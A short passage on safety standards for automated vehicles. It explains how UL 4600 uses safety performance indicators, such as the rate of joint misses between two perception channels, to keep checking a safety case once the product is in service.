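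None of the three standards sets a maximum correlation, so assessors have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking the safety case once the product is in service, using *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the safety case's claims still hold. For two perception channels, the rate of joint misses would be a suitable indicator. The operator would have to measure it against an independent record of the road, and revise the safety case if joint misses were more common than the case had assumed.
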